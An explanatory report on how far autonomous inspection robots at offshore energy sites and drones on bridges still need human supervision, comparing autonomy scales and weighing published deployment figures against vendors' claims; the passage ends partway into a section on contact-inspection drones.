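# Human oversight of autonomous robots that inspect offshore energy sites and bridges

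## What do inspection robots do, and what is there to oversee?

Inspection robots carry cameras and other sensors to parts of a structure that people could otherwise reach only by rope, boat, scaffold or diving. They examine oil and gas platforms, wind turbines, pipelines and cables at sea, and bridges and other structures on land. They gather evidence of cracks, corrosion, leaks, loose fasteners and scour (the washing away of seabed around a foundation by currents). The structure's owner uses that evidence to decide whether to repair something, inspect it again later or leave it alone. Human oversight means a person's ability and duty to watch such a robot's work, understand it, and stop or correct it.

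Much of the appeal of inspection robots is that they reduce the need to send engineers to equipment that is hard to reach. *A Review* (Mitchell, Blanche and colleagues, 2021), a survey of robotics and AI for offshore wind, puts operation and maintenance at 25 to 30% of a wind farm's lifetime cost. It also cites an estimate from the Crown Estate, which leases out British seabed, that 80% of this cost comes from getting engineers to the equipment. *LOTUSim-Energy* (Grosset, Dubromel and colleagues, 2026) gives a wider range for maintenance, 15 to 35% of lifetime cost. On either figure, a robot that saves boat trips saves a significant amount of money, and it also keeps people out of some dangerous places.

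### The robots and the places they work

Aerial drones inspect structures at height. They take over from technicians who hang on ropes beside wind turbine blades, often after a crossing of up to four hours in rough seas, and from bridge inspectors who work high above water or beside moving traffic. Crawlers hold on to the surface they inspect. OEDigital's *Robotics* (2020) describes one called BladeBUG, which walks along a turbine blade to check its leading edge when the wind is too strong for drones.

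Robots that inspect the decks of oil and gas platforms usually have four legs or wheels, and they make rounds with cameras, thermal cameras, microphones and gas sensors. People there face the risk of fire, explosion and exposure to hydrogen sulphide, a gas that is deadly at high concentrations.

Two main kinds of vehicle work underwater. A pilot steers a remotely operated vehicle (ROV), usually through a cable, while an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) follows its own mission plan. *Docking and Persistent Operations for a Resident Underwater Vehicle* (Günzel, Kasparavičiūtė and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators typically send AUVs with sonar over broad areas and use ROVs for close, manual inspection of complicated structures. Both take the place of divers, who work in cold, currents and poor visibility and cannot always surface quickly when something fails. Uncrewed surface vessels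 map the seabed or support other robots. The main dangers to a human crew at the surface are waves and the step from a moving boat to a fixed ladder.

The distinction between ROVs and AUVs has become less clear. JPT's *Why Always-Available Underwater Drones Could Transform Subsea Operations* reports that the Hydrone-R, a vehicle made by the Italian contractor Saipem, can run as a tethered ROV, a wireless ROV, a supervised AUV or an AUV. It is therefore hard to tell from a machine's name who is controlling it on a given day.

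The Hydrone-R is also a resident robot, one that stays at the site, charges at a dock and starts missions without a crew travelling to it. Marine Technology News has noted that the industry has no agreed definition of a resident system, including how long it must stay underwater. Günzel and colleagues describe resident underwater vehicles as still uncommon. Their operators often work in a remote operations centre, a control room, usually on shore, where they supervise or steer robots at other sites.

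### One inspection, from launch to repair order

Before a drone inspects a turbine blade, for example, somebody picks the turbine, stops the rotor, checks the wind and sets the flight path. The drone then flies along each face of the blade, taking photographs at a steady distance. Afterward, a person or a program marks anything suspicious in the photographs, and somebody has to judge whether a dark line is a crack, a scratch or dirt, and how deep it probably goes. Finally, whoever is responsible for the turbine orders a repair, books another inspection, keeps the turbine stopped, or does nothing.

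That sequence contains three jobs: moving (steering the robot), reading (judging its data for defects) and deciding (choosing what to do about the structure). Different people often do these jobs already. For example, Mitchell and colleagues say the drone company Cyberhawk sends qualified pilots together with an experienced inspection engineer.

The split is a simpler version of a well-known one. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Within one system, each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In an inspection, moving the robot serves to acquire information, reading is the analysis, and deciding is the selection. The action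 is the repair, which comes after the inspection.

Günzel and colleagues tested a small ROV that moved autonomously at a depth of 90 metres off Norway. It docked by itself in 90% of attempts and completed inspection circuits of its own docking station within four minutes. The trial validated navigation by sound and by printed markers that the camera recognised, but it did not test whether the ROV could find cracks. The team left a data cable attached, partly so that people could intervene.

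Even the task of moving a robot can be split between a person and software. *Symbiotic System of Systems Design for Safe and Resilient Autonomous Robotics* (2021) divides a wheeled robot's inspection of a confined space into eight stages. A person first drives the robot around to map the area and selects the waypoints. Software then computes the most efficient route between them. At each stop, the operator sets the direction in which the robot's arm scans the wall with radar. The robot would look autonomous to someone who saw only the driving between waypoints, even though a person had chosen what it would inspect.

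*Communication Architecture for Autonomous Power-to-X Platforms* (2025) describes a design for a legged offshore-platform robot that divides the work differently. (Power-to-X plants turn electricity into hydrogen or other fuels.) The robot walks routine rounds between waypoints, and AI models flag odd temperatures or sounds, so software handles routine movement and the first reading of the data. An employee on shore takes the controls for specific tasks. A pilot could also fly a drone entirely by hand while software reads every photograph, the reverse of the Norwegian trial.

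Grosset and colleagues list typical offshore wind tasks with a degree of autonomy for each:

| Task | Robot | Control of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Scour survey around a foundation | ROV, AUV or surface vessel | Automatic |
| Cable route and burial depth | AUV or surface vessel | Automatic |
| Blade surface scan | Drone | Shared or automatic |
| Tower corrosion and fasteners | Drone | Manual from a distance, or shared |
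| Corrosion protection on submerged steel | ROV | Manual from a distance, or shared |

The list comes from a simulator whose makers have run only some of the tasks from start to finish, so it is better evidence of what engineers expect than of what operators do. Still, it is plausible that long surveys of open seabed run automatically while a person controls close work on a particular bolt or anode. In the simulated inspections, the operator watches ship traffic and battery charge and controls the camera closely to assess possible cracks. Operators spend more of their effort on this kind of observation as steering becomes automatic.

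So the statement that a robot is autonomous answers very little until somebody adds which job it does alone.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in an automated process by its relation to a loop of sensing and acting. A person in the loop must approve or perform each action, while a person on the loop watches and can intervene. When people are out of the loop, nobody watches while the robot works. Nahavandi's *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* explains that a machine with a person in the loop works for a while, then stops until a command arrives, whereas one with a person on the loop can finish the task unless somebody interrupts. When a robot carries out a mission by itself while a person watches or is on call, the arrangement is commonly called supervised autonomy.

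Some definitions are looser, such as the one in the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications. It counts a spam filter or an automated lending decision as having a human on the loop as long as people can override the result afterwards. That works for email and for some analysis of inspection data, since an engineer can reopen last week's photographs and find a crack that the software missed, provided the crack has not grown too far by then. It does not work for a robot's movements, because a person has to stop a drone before it hits a blade.

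The communication link also limits what a person can oversee. Günzel and colleagues list sound as the long-range channel underwater, but it carries little data. Their optical link worked over 20 to 30 metres when well aligned. An untethered vehicle far from its dock may be able to send its position and a few status messages but no live video, so the person on shore is on the loop only in a limited sense.

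One inspection can combine all three arrangements. A vehicle might survey a cable with nobody watching, software might sort the sonar images while an analyst checks its work, and an engineer might have to sign the order before a repair ship sails.

### The scale from level 0 to level 5

Mitchell and colleagues rank robots on a six-step scale of autonomy. The right-hand column below shows what each step means for the drone flight around a blade.

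| Level | Meaning | The drone flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | A person steers by remote control, typically with the robot in sight | The pilot flies every pass by hand |
| 1, operational assistance | A person steers; the robot has minor safety functions | The pilot flies, and the drone brakes before it touches the blade |
| 2, partial automation | The robot does some tasks alone under supervision; the person answers for its safety | The drone flies the passes while the pilot watches |
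| 3, conditional operation | The robot works alone in well-defined conditions | The drone flies the whole pattern in daylight and light wind |
| 4, high automation | The robot works alone in many situations and may suggest changes; a person can take back control at any point | The drone handles varied turbines and weather and proposes a better route |
| 5, full and trusted autonomy | A person assigns the mission; the robot completes it safely despite unforeseen events | A person names the turbine, and the drone does the rest, sudden squalls included |

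They placed Cyberhawk's inspection drone at level 3 on this scale, BladeBUG at level 2, and a snake-shaped underwater robot and two robots with legs at level 4. Even a level 5 robot may refer a decision to a person in extreme cases.

Level 3 depends on operating limits, the stated conditions, such as wind, light, place and task, within which a robot may work by itself. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) describes the equivalent for driverless cars, the operational design domain, and adds that a system able to work in very diverse conditions is more autonomous than one confined to controlled surroundings. A level is almost meaningless without its limits, because a drone that flies without a pilot on calm days may need one in strong wind.

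The scale is a tolerable shorthand for how autonomously a drone moves, but the right-hand column shows that the photographs go to the same engineer at every level. A drone could reach level 5 without software that can tell a crack from a streak of dirt, and without any authority over repairs.

Levels of autonomy also leave out the consequences of errors. A drone that photographs a blade from several metres away and one that presses an ultrasonic probe against it could share a level, though a small steering error matters far more for the drone in contact. Parasuraman and colleagues treated the consequences of a wrong decision or action as a separate criterion, to weigh alongside the machine's reliability when choosing how far to automate. Errors in reading the inspection data also vary in seriousness, from a missed paint blister, which matters little, to a missed crack in a load-bearing weld,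 which may have serious consequences.

Older critics rejected such scales altogether. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board panel advising the US Secretary of Defense reviewed many studies of autonomy levels and found the levels unhelpful for design. The panel objected that levels draw attention to the computer and away from how computer and operator divide the work, and that they wrongly imply one level for a whole mission. In the blade flight, for example, a drone may take off and follow its path automatically, then hand control to a pilot who wants a closer look at one spot.

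Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that more automation need not mean less human control, and he plots the two on separate axes. A modern camera automates a great deal, but its user still feels in charge of the picture. An airbag is highly automated and gives people almost no control, which is appropriate because nobody could react in time. He argues from design examples rather than an experiment, but the argument fits inspection well. A drone has to stop automatically before it hits a turbine blade, and this doesn't reduce the engineer's control over which marks get a second look.

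Autonomy level numbers do not carry over from one scale to another. JPT puts current subsea robots at about level 4 on its scale, where an operator is in the loop and can veto operations. On that scale, the robot works without an operator only at level 6. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, a level 4 robot works alone in many situations while a person keeps the option of taking over. A buyer who compared two data sheets by level alone could easily choose the wrong machine.

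### Leaving the site and giving up control

Accounts of offshore robotics often treat two changes as one: removing people from the hazard and removing them from control. In *The ORCA Hub*, a description of a British research programme, Hastie, Lohan and colleagues (2018) give the industry's long-term vision as "a completely autonomous offshore energy field, operated, inspected and maintained from the shore." If people operate the field from shore, nobody is on site, but the field is not autonomous in the sense of having no human control. Mitchell and colleagues likewise give level 4 to Oseberg H, a Norwegian oil platform that needs only two maintenance visits a year, while describing it as remotely operated.

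The difference between removing the crew and removing human control is easier to see in shipping. *Autonomous shipping* lists four degrees of autonomy that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, set out for a review of its treaties. In degree one, seafarers are aboard and some operations run automatically, at times unsupervised. In degree two, people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers aboard can take over. In degree three, no seafarers are aboard, but a person still steers the ship remotely. The ship's own system makes the decisions only in degree four.

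The same holds for inspection robots. Oceaneering's *Liberty Resident System* describes an underwater robot that needs no ship above it, but people in a control room on shore operate it through a mobile-phone link on a buoy. In flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), the responsible person cannot see the drone directly. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the ordinary American rule requires a pilot or a chain of observers to keep the drone in view throughout the flight. A BVLOS drone may fly itself, or a pilot in another city may steer it using its camera. Conversely, a drone can fly its own path under a bridge while the crew that launched it stands below.

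Keeping people off ropes, out of the water and away from poisonous gas is a strong reason to send a robot, but not a reason to stop supervising it, because a supervisor on shore is not exposed to those dangers. Removing the supervisor needs some other justification, such as cost, a shortage of staff, a data link too weak for supervision, or evidence that the robot does as well alone. Supervising from a distance also has drawbacks. *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, published by the ship certifier DNV, explains that when a vessel is controlled remotely, safety depends on the control room, the data link and the people as much as on the machine.

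Whether inspection robots will continue to need human oversight therefore depends on the job. For each task, within stated operating limits, which of moving, reading and deciding still needs a person? Must that person approve each step, or can they just watch and intervene in time if needed? If nobody will be watching, what must be in place first, and who must be convinced that it works?

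## How much do robots offshore already do by themselves?

By late 2026, robots at several offshore sites were running routine inspection rounds and surveys with nobody steering them. In nearly every case, a person on shore had planned or started the mission and could interrupt it. Only one of the main deployments below has a published figure for how often that person had to step in. The robot's maker says it completed 80% of its missions without intervention. Most of the other figures also come from companies that sell the robots or the service, and these figures tend to cover days, distance or inspections rather than interventions.

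### Hydrone-R on the seabed at Njord

Saipem's Hydrone-R has the longest record. It works at Njord, an oil and gas field off Norway that the energy company Equinor operates. Offshore Engineer's *Equinor Extends Saipem's Subsea Robotics Contract off Norway* (2026) reports that it has spent about 800 days on the seabed, 240 of them continuous. Saipem's pilots work from a control centre in Stavanger, connected to the drone through the platform above it. They can steer it in real time or upload a mission for it to carry out by itself. Saipem's *Hydrone-R achieves important milestone of uninterrupted subsea operations* describes the centre as "fully supervising" the operations in both modes. On this description, a person starts every mission, and the drone acts by itself only between the upload and its return to the dock.

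The 800 days include time that the drone spent parked or under a pilot's control, so they don't measure how much of the work was autonomous. For the drone's first stay, which began in June 2023 and lasted 165 days, JPT reports more than 280 dockings and undockings, 35 manipulations such as opening and closing valves, and "more than 10 autonomous and tethered missions". If an outing consists of one undocking and one docking, the drone made about 140 outings, slightly less than one a day. Autonomous missions seem to have been a small part of those outings.

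The second stay went further. Offshore's *Saipem and Equinor complete record-breaking autonomous mission* (2025) relays Equinor's account, in which the drone did its first untethered, autonomous work between May 2024 and January 2025. It inspected equipment and seabed below the platform and tested its leak detection. It did so alongside its regular job as a work-class (heavy-duty) ROV in support of daily drilling. Equinor planned to concentrate more on autonomous missions afterwards. (JPT spreads the 240 continuous days over both stays, but Equinor's dates fit a single dive.)

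In early 2026 Saipem reported that the drone had carried out "hundreds of missions" at Njord without a support vessel, including an untethered survey of a coral area. At the end of 2025 the drone supported the start-up of a well while waves reached 12.5 metres, too rough for a conventional work-class ROV. That is a good reason to keep a robot on the seabed, below the weather, but it is weaker evidence of autonomy because Saipem's count does not separate missions the drone ran alone from those that pilots steered.

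Saipem's engineers have also reported 99.9% availability, according to JPT's *Oceangoing Robots Show Off Their Potential at OTC*, an account of papers at an offshore technology conference. Availability normally measures whether equipment is ready when needed, so a drone that a pilot steered by hand every day could have the same figure.

Equinor's original plans were more ambitious. When Equinor (2019) announced the ten-year contract, whose fixed part was worth about EUR 40 million, it expected the drone to start work in 2020 and said it might be autonomous for months between maintenance visits. The first stay on the seabed came three years late. The contract also required a permanent presence in Norway and Norwegian-speaking personnel, so Equinor was paying for people as well as the robot from the start.

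In November 2026 Equinor extended the service to the end of 2034. The extension is better evidence of usefulness than a supplier's announcement, because Equinor had already used the service for several years and presumably finds it worth its price. But the extended service still includes the control centre and a steered work-class ROV.

### Other underwater vehicles

Equinor is still testing whether underwater drones can do more alone. In June the survey company PXGEO announced a one-year agreement with Equinor to verify autonomous docking and inspection with Saab's Sabertooth vehicle, according to Offshore Engineer's *PXGEO Secures Equinor Deal for Autonomous Subsea Inspection Trials* (2026). Marine Technology News' *Equinor Launches Marine Robotics Test Center for Offshore Ops (Video)* (2026) reports that in October Equinor opened a test centre at its Kårstø gas plant, where companies can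 qualify marine robots at depths of 25, 140 and 250 metres.

In *Investing in autonomous*, an article in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's journal, an Equinor project manager describes a concept for a drone that would stay on the seabed at Snøhvit, an Arctic gas field, and run "without control". The field's owners have not gone ahead with it. Conventional ROVs still dominate underwater work off Norway, according to the article.

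Jan Siesjö, who manages Saab's own AUV, the Sabertooth, told JPT that the AUVs on the market are "slightly more intelligent than or on par with your average washing machine". He said they can follow waypoints, avoid obstacles and do a few other things, but are nowhere near the level of a self-driving car in a city.

Other trials have also satisfied the oil companies involved. *Surveys, Offshore Energy Inspections Leverage Autonomous Technology* (Laursen, 2026) reports that Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, put Saipem's FlatFish vehicle through acceptance tests that included several "fully autonomous" missions. FlatFish inspected structures and pipelines, measured wall thickness and checked corrosion protection, and Petrobras approved the final phase of the project. In the North Sea, the oil company Aker BP spent ten days inspecting equipment at its Alvheim field with an autonomous drone.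 Its operations manager wanted to know whether the method was cheaper and gave better data, and JPT's *Aker BP and DeepOcean Complete Autonomous Inspection Trials* quotes the manager's answer as "definitely yes". Aker BP was a customer, but it had also helped to fund the drone.

Some of the benefits that companies attribute to autonomy come from remote control alone. Oceaneering's *Liberty™ E-ROV Enables Remote Subsea IMR at Åsgard B* (2026) reports that Liberty, operated from shore, did 56 days of inspection, maintenance and repair at a Norwegian field, with less need for ships and fewer people offshore.

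### Flying and walking on platforms

An inspection engineer at a control centre in Stavanger piloted a drone over the North Sea. The drone is kept in a dock on the Edvard Grieg platform, which Aker BP operates. Aker Solutions (2025), the supplier, announced the flight in June 2025 as a milestone for its "autonomous drones", while Aker BP called it a "remote-controlled offshore drone flight". The drone has software for autonomous navigation, but neither company says how much of the flight the software handled.

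Besides the pilot, the operation involves control room staff, who monitor air and ship traffic and keep in touch with the platform's managers and its helicopter landing officer. Aker Solutions, the supplier, estimates that autonomous drones could cut inspection costs by up to 70% and deliver results within hours, compared with days for manual drone work, but this flight did not test that forecast. Aker BP described the flight as a source of experience for improving the system "toward full operational deployment", so in mid-2025 the drone was not yet a routine service.

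Aker BP has also tested the Taurob Inspector, a wheeled or tracked robot, on the same platform. Aker Solutions' *Successful robotics pilot boosts remote capabilities in Yggdrasil development* reports that Aker BP's staff in Stavanger sometimes steered the robot remotely and sometimes scheduled autonomous rounds for it. The robot took pictures and measured temperature and gas. Aker BP wants such robots for Yggdrasil, a new development due to start production in 2027, whose central platform will later have periods with nobody aboard. The company treats the Edvard Grieg trial as one step in qualifying them.

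Some flying robots still need a crew on site. BP and the robotics company Avestec tested a drone that carries a small magnetic crawler to pipes under a platform deck, sets it down and picks it up again. According to JPT's conference account, the method needed two people, half as many as a traditional inspection there.

### Six months on an unstaffed Shell platform

The most informative figures come from ExRobotics, a Dutch company whose robot worked on a Shell platform 175 km offshore. The platform normally has no crew, and the nearest staffed installation is 16 km away. *Inspection robots complete six months of offshore missions* (Mildon, 2026), written by the company's chief executive, describes the deployment. The robot drove along narrow corridors and over open steel grating, stopped at 20 points on each round, and returned to a charging dock. It recorded pressures, temperatures, vibration,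 images and signs of leaks.

A supervisor more than 1,000 km away monitored the missions and could review alerts, and engineers on shore analysed the data. After a shutdown or an odd reading, the robot could inspect the equipment before the engineers decided whether anyone needed to travel there. Mildon explains who or what did each of the three jobs, which few companies do. Software moved the robot with some human help, and people interpreted the data and made the decisions.

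Over six months, the robot completed 80% of its missions without intervention and the rest after "minor remote adjustments". Nobody had to service it on the platform. Mildon doesn't say what the adjustments were, or what would have happened without them. Those details matter because a robot that stops at a misplaced toolbox and waits for instructions has failed much less badly than one that keeps driving.

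His other totals suggest the robot may have done fewer rounds than the two a day he reports. He counts a total of 1,997 inspection points, enough for about 100 rounds of 20 points each, but two rounds a day for six months would be roughly 360. Perhaps the robot stood idle for long periods, skipped points, or went out less often than planned. The reported distance of 9.33 km also fits the lower number better, because 100 rounds would average 93 metres each, while 360 would average only 26 metres, which is very short for a tour of 20 stops.

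If the robot made about 100 rounds, and each counted as a mission, someone stepped in on about 20 of them, or once every nine days. If it made 360 rounds, someone stepped in once every two or three days. Either way, the robot still needed a supervisor, though that person had little to do compared with a drone pilot.

Laursen's earlier article, *Patrolling Robots Take Their Next Steps Offshore*, quotes ExRobotics' commercial director as saying that its robot had operated for six months offshore "without human intervention". That robot was on an unstaffed platform in South East Asia, and someone programmed it from an office in Kuala Lumpur 1,000 km away, so it is probably the same one. The claim is compatible with Mildon's 80% only if "intervention" means travelling to the robot and repairing it. That definition is sensible for an owner worried about the price of a helicopter trip, but it leaves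 out remote interventions, which matter when deciding whether the robot needs a supervisor.

Offshore deployments of autonomous inspection robots were still rare in 2025. The head of Energy Robotics, whose software runs inspection robots from several makers, told Laursen that his company had "a couple of offshore deployments" and many more in refineries.

### ANYmal X and the 120,000 inspections

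ANYmal X is a four-legged robot that the Swiss company ANYbotics built for places with potentially explosive gas. In late October 2026, MarineLink's *ANYbotics Delivers Explosion-Protected Inspection Robots for Offshore Energy* (2026) reported that deliveries had begun, with Equinor and the ingredients maker DSM-Firmenich among the first customers. Robotics & Automation News (2022) had reported that deliveries would begin in mid-2023. Like Hydrone-R, ANYmal X arrived about three years late, and buyers would be wise to allow for similar delays from other suppliers.

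ANYbotics also reports more than 120,000 autonomous inspections a month. Its existing robots do these for over 50 customers in the power, metals and materials industries, so the figure is not evidence about offshore work. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum* puts the number of robots in use at 200. That gives about 600 inspections per robot per month, or 20 a day, and fewer if the fleet has grown since. The ExRobotics robot made 20 stops on a single round, so an "inspection" in ANYbotics' total is probably one reading of one pump or gauge rather than a whole mission.

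The evidence on ANYmal X so far comes mainly from trials. MarineLink mentions hundreds of missions since 2023 at companies including BP, Shell and Petrobras, but doesn't say how many failed. ANYbotics' *ANYmal X complete Five-Week Test Program at Equinor Lab* reports over 30 autonomous missions at Kårstø, about one a day, in rain and strong wind. That count includes only completed missions, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Operators steered the robot remotely on some other missions, and ANYbotics engineers helped on site at first, then left Equinor's staff to run it.

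On Aker BP's Valhall platform, testers practised taking over from the robot. They launched a mission, interrupted it, controlled the robot from shore to investigate something, and then let it resume, according to Robotics & Automation News' *ANYbotics provides four-legged robot to inspect offshore oil rigs in Europe*. This is supervised autonomy with the person on the loop. It also suggests why a raw intervention rate can mislead, because interrupting a round to look at a suspicious valve is a good use of a robot that is working properly.

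Equinor uses an older model, ANYmal D, at Northern Lights, a carbon dioxide storage terminal on the Norwegian coast. The terminal normally has no staff and its control room is half an hour away, so it resembles an unstaffed offshore platform, but it is on land and easier to reach. According to ANYbotics' *ANYmal deployed at Northern Lights CCS Facility*, staff plan missions in Equinor's own software and can watch and control the robot from their phones. Within two weeks of arriving, the robot ran a mission with no supervisor on site, but the software to analyze its data and report anomalies automatically was still unfinished.

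### Vessels that people run from shore

Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, runs vessels from control centres on land. For coastal surveillance in the Middle East, it operates several uncrewed vessels at once, while people on shore monitor them and intervene when necessary. Its large survey ships for energy companies still carry a reduced crew. Specialists on shore control some of the sensors, watch for marine mammals, and check and process the data.

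Haagensen (2026), president of the company's data services, generalizes from this in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, arguing that control is "redistributed, not removed". Machines take over the repetitive work, while people concentrate on decisions that are complex, ambiguous or critical to safety. He adds that distance makes some things harder. Nobody can walk over and fix a fault, so staff have to plan in advance how to recover from one, and they must rely on data instead of looking for themselves. He gives no figure for how often they intervene.

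Robot makers sound more confident. Saipem describes "fully autonomous" missions, and Mildon writes that "Offshore autonomy is no longer experimental." They disagree with Haagensen less than it seems, because a claim of full autonomy usually concerns one mission, while Haagensen is talking about the whole operation around it. Hydrone-R can inspect a pipeline with nobody steering, while staff in a control room in Stavanger remain responsible for it all year.

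A manufacturer also gains from presenting its robot as independent, while Ocean Infinity gains from presenting its staff as a strength because it sells surveys that they run. Still, Haagensen's description fits the published details better, because in every case where a company says who was watching one of these robots at sea, someone on shore could step in.

Companies may keep these supervisors because a contract or the law requires it, or out of caution with an expensive machine, so their presence doesn't prove that the robots need them. Testing whether the supervision is necessary would require a record of each intervention and a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without it. None of these companies has published such a record.

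An uncrewed vessel has covered about 23,000 km surveying British offshore wind farms, according to Windtech International's *Uncrewed survey vessel completes 12,500 nautical miles across UK offshore wind farms*. The distance is good evidence of endurance, and covering it without a crew aboard saved people a lot of time at sea. But it doesn't show whether software steered the vessel or a person on shore did.

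Energy companies increasingly buy such surveys as a service. Offshore Engineer's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the supplier owns the vessel, controls the mission from a remote operations centre and delivers processed data. The client may never deal with the robot. The supplier handles the robot's movement and much of the reading of its data, but the client still has to decide what to do about a cable that has lost its covering of sand.

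Laursen reports that Equans, which maintains wind farm substations, is preparing to station ANYmal robots on them to check alarms. More than 70% of turbine alarms are typically false, and each can send a boat out unnecessarily. People on shore could steer the robot to the equipment, look at it and judge the alarm themselves without sending a boat.

### Who does which job

The table compares the cases by job. "Not stated" means that the companies' accounts of the deployment do not say.

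| Deployment | Moving | Reading | Deciding | Missions without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrone-R, Njord | Pilots on shore steer, or upload a mission that the drone runs alone | Not stated | Not stated | No rate published |
| Drone, Edvard Grieg | Inspection engineer on shore, with navigation software | Not stated | Not stated | No rate published |
| ExRobotics robot, Shell platform | Robot alone, with remote help on some missions | Engineers on shore | Engineers on shore | 80% (maker's figure) |
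| ANYmal D, Northern Lights (on land) | Robot alone; staff plan and watch remotely | Automatic analysis unfinished | Not stated | No rate published |
| Ocean Infinity's energy surveys | Reduced crew aboard, with support from shore | Specialists on shore | People on shore or in the client's office | No rate published |

The companies describe in detail how their robots move but often leave out the other two jobs. When they do mention deciding, they describe a person doing it. In a 2025 study for the Norwegian regulator, the research institute SINTEF found, according to the regulator's journal, that controlling ROVs from land does not fundamentally change how companies assess the condition of subsea equipment.

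None of the companies describing these deployments reports a mission that it had to abandon, although some missions must have gone wrong over hundreds of days at sea. JPT's conference account does describe failures, but of an underwater robot called Mobot, which Shell and Hughes Aircraft built in the 1960s to reduce the need for divers. Mobot became tangled or broke down so often that divers nicknamed it their best friend, because they were paid to rescue it. It still stayed in use for about ten years. A robot can evidently be useful while needing regular help, so the success of today's deployments is weak evidence that their supervisors have become unnecessary.

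## How much of a bridge inspection can a drone do by itself?

Drones can do much of the flying in a bridge inspection by themselves, but very little else. They can fly to viewpoints that an engineer has chosen, avoid obstacles on the way and take the photographs. In a few tests, they have also pressed a measuring probe against steel without a pilot. People still choose what to inspect, do most of the tapping and measuring, and judge how bad the damage is.

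### Looking, tapping and measuring

*Traffic Disruption-free Bridge Inspection Initiative with Robotic Systems* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study for seven state transport departments, describes how engineers inspected three ordinary highway bridges in Missouri. The engineers photographed the deck and supports, then walked underneath looking for loose bolts and deformed members. They compared what they saw with the previous report, photographed new damage and measured cracks with a gauge. Each inspection took about half an hour. High bridges take longer because inspectors may need a snooper truck, which parks on the deck and lowers them over the side.

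Much routine inspection happens at a distance. When the US National Academies surveyed inspectors about how close they get, 18 of the 28 answers were "close enough" to judge the condition by eye, and only two were arm's length. Inspectors listed binoculars three times as often as drones among their usual tools. A drone with a good camera should be a good alternative to binoculars.

Drones compare less well with human inspectors on parts that must be inspected from within arm's length, such as steel members whose failure could bring down part of a bridge. National Academies' *Findings and Applications* describes a drone that flew inside a steel truss and photographed the plates joining its members. The photographs gave less detail than an arm's-length inspection would. The paper recommends that drone for checks of overall condition, such as looking for distorted members and worn paint.

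Inspectors also tap concrete and listen for the hollow sound of a loose layer, and they use ultrasound to measure how much steel remains after corrosion. An ordinary camera can do neither. A thermal camera can reveal loose concrete from the air, but only while the deck is warming up or cooling down.

Chen and colleagues tried drones and other robots on 59 bridges. Branches, high water, tight spaces and bad weather kept the drones away from some areas, which the team photographed with a handheld camera. The team also chose not to fly one drone at a bridge over a road because of the traffic below. On short bridges, the drones took about as long as people, and any time saved was negligible compared with the drive to the site. The team expects much larger time savings on long bridges.

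The researchers, who built some of the robots themselves, concluded that people cover the surface more completely, while robots with several sensors can find more types of defect. In their proposed procedure, a drone screens the bridge from 1.5 to 3 metres away, then looks more closely at suspicious areas, and inspectors verify any severe damage.

### The Berkeley flights for California

In *Autonomous Drone Prototype for Bridge Inspection and Maintenance* (2025), Su, Yang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how much of the visual inspection a drone could do alone. They did the work for Caltrans, California's transport department. Commercial drones usually follow waypoints on a GPS map, but a bridge can block GPS signals, so the team built a drone that navigates by camera.

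An engineer first opens a 3D model of the bridge and places virtual cameras wherever they need a photograph. The program previews each picture, so the engineer can ask for finer detail on a pier than on the deck. The drone also needs a 3D map of its surroundings. Somebody carried the drone around the structure while its camera recorded, and software built the map from the recording.

In flight, the drone estimates its movement from camera images and motion sensors. Small errors build up, so it also compares the images with the stored map to correct its estimated position. Another program detects obstacles and computes a safe path 30 times a second.

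The first test took place indoors, around a large laboratory press. The team chose three viewpoints and put a collision risk between the first two. The drone reached all three, with average position errors of 8 to 20 cm.

The second test was at a three-span concrete bridge. The drone completed five viewpoints, and its photographs showed mineral deposits on a girder and corrosion near the top of a pier.

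The third was at a steel truss bridge, where the drone had more trouble. The light was uneven, plants moved in the wind, and the camera had little to track on the plain steel. The position estimate drifted, so the team limited the drone's height to about 1.3 metres above the deck for safety. It completed its five viewpoints, but a person standing on the deck could have taken photographs from that height.

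People did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests:

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Photographing the bridge to build the 3D model | A pilot, flying a drone by hand |
| Choosing the viewpoints | People, using the 3D model |
| Recording the surroundings for the map | A person carrying the drone |
| Lining up the model with the map | A person |
| Starting take-off and landing | The operator |
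| Flying to each viewpoint, avoiding obstacles, taking the picture | Software |
| Moving on to the next viewpoint | Software, after the operator's command |
| Finding defects in the photographs | The research team |

The operator supervised the drone as it flew to a viewpoint (on the loop) and had to give permission each time it waited to continue (in the loop). The operator could order an emergency stop, though Su and colleagues don't report whether anyone did. The software could presumably do without the wait for permission, which was a safety measure. The preparation looks harder to automate. The team lined up the model and the map by hand because the detailed model was too demanding for their computers, and they list automatic choice of viewpoints as future work.

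Caltrans' *Development of Autonomous Drone Inspection for Bridge Maintenance* (2025) treats the close match between the planned and actual photographs as validation of the method. The match does show that the drone can fly to planned viewpoints, at least for the ten tested on two bridges. But a full inspection needs far more photographs. Chen and colleagues, for example, overlapped theirs by 80% to cover the surface.

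The match is much weaker evidence that the drone can inspect a bridge. Su and colleagues explain that a crack wider than 0.05 inches (1.3 mm) typically indicates poor condition in a concrete girder, but they did not test whether the drone's photographs would reveal one. Caltrans had also planned to compare the flights with its existing drone inspections, but the final report does not include the comparison. It is therefore unclear whether the autonomous drone did better or worse than a pilot would have.

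### Drones that touch the structure

Touching a bridge is harder for a drone than photographing it, because pushing against a surface also pushes the drone away. Scherer's *Aerial Contact Sensing for Improved Inspection of Transportation Infrastructure* describes an early Carnegie Mellon University attempt at contact inspection. An inspector would click on a spot in the live video, and the drone would fly there and hold a sensor against it.

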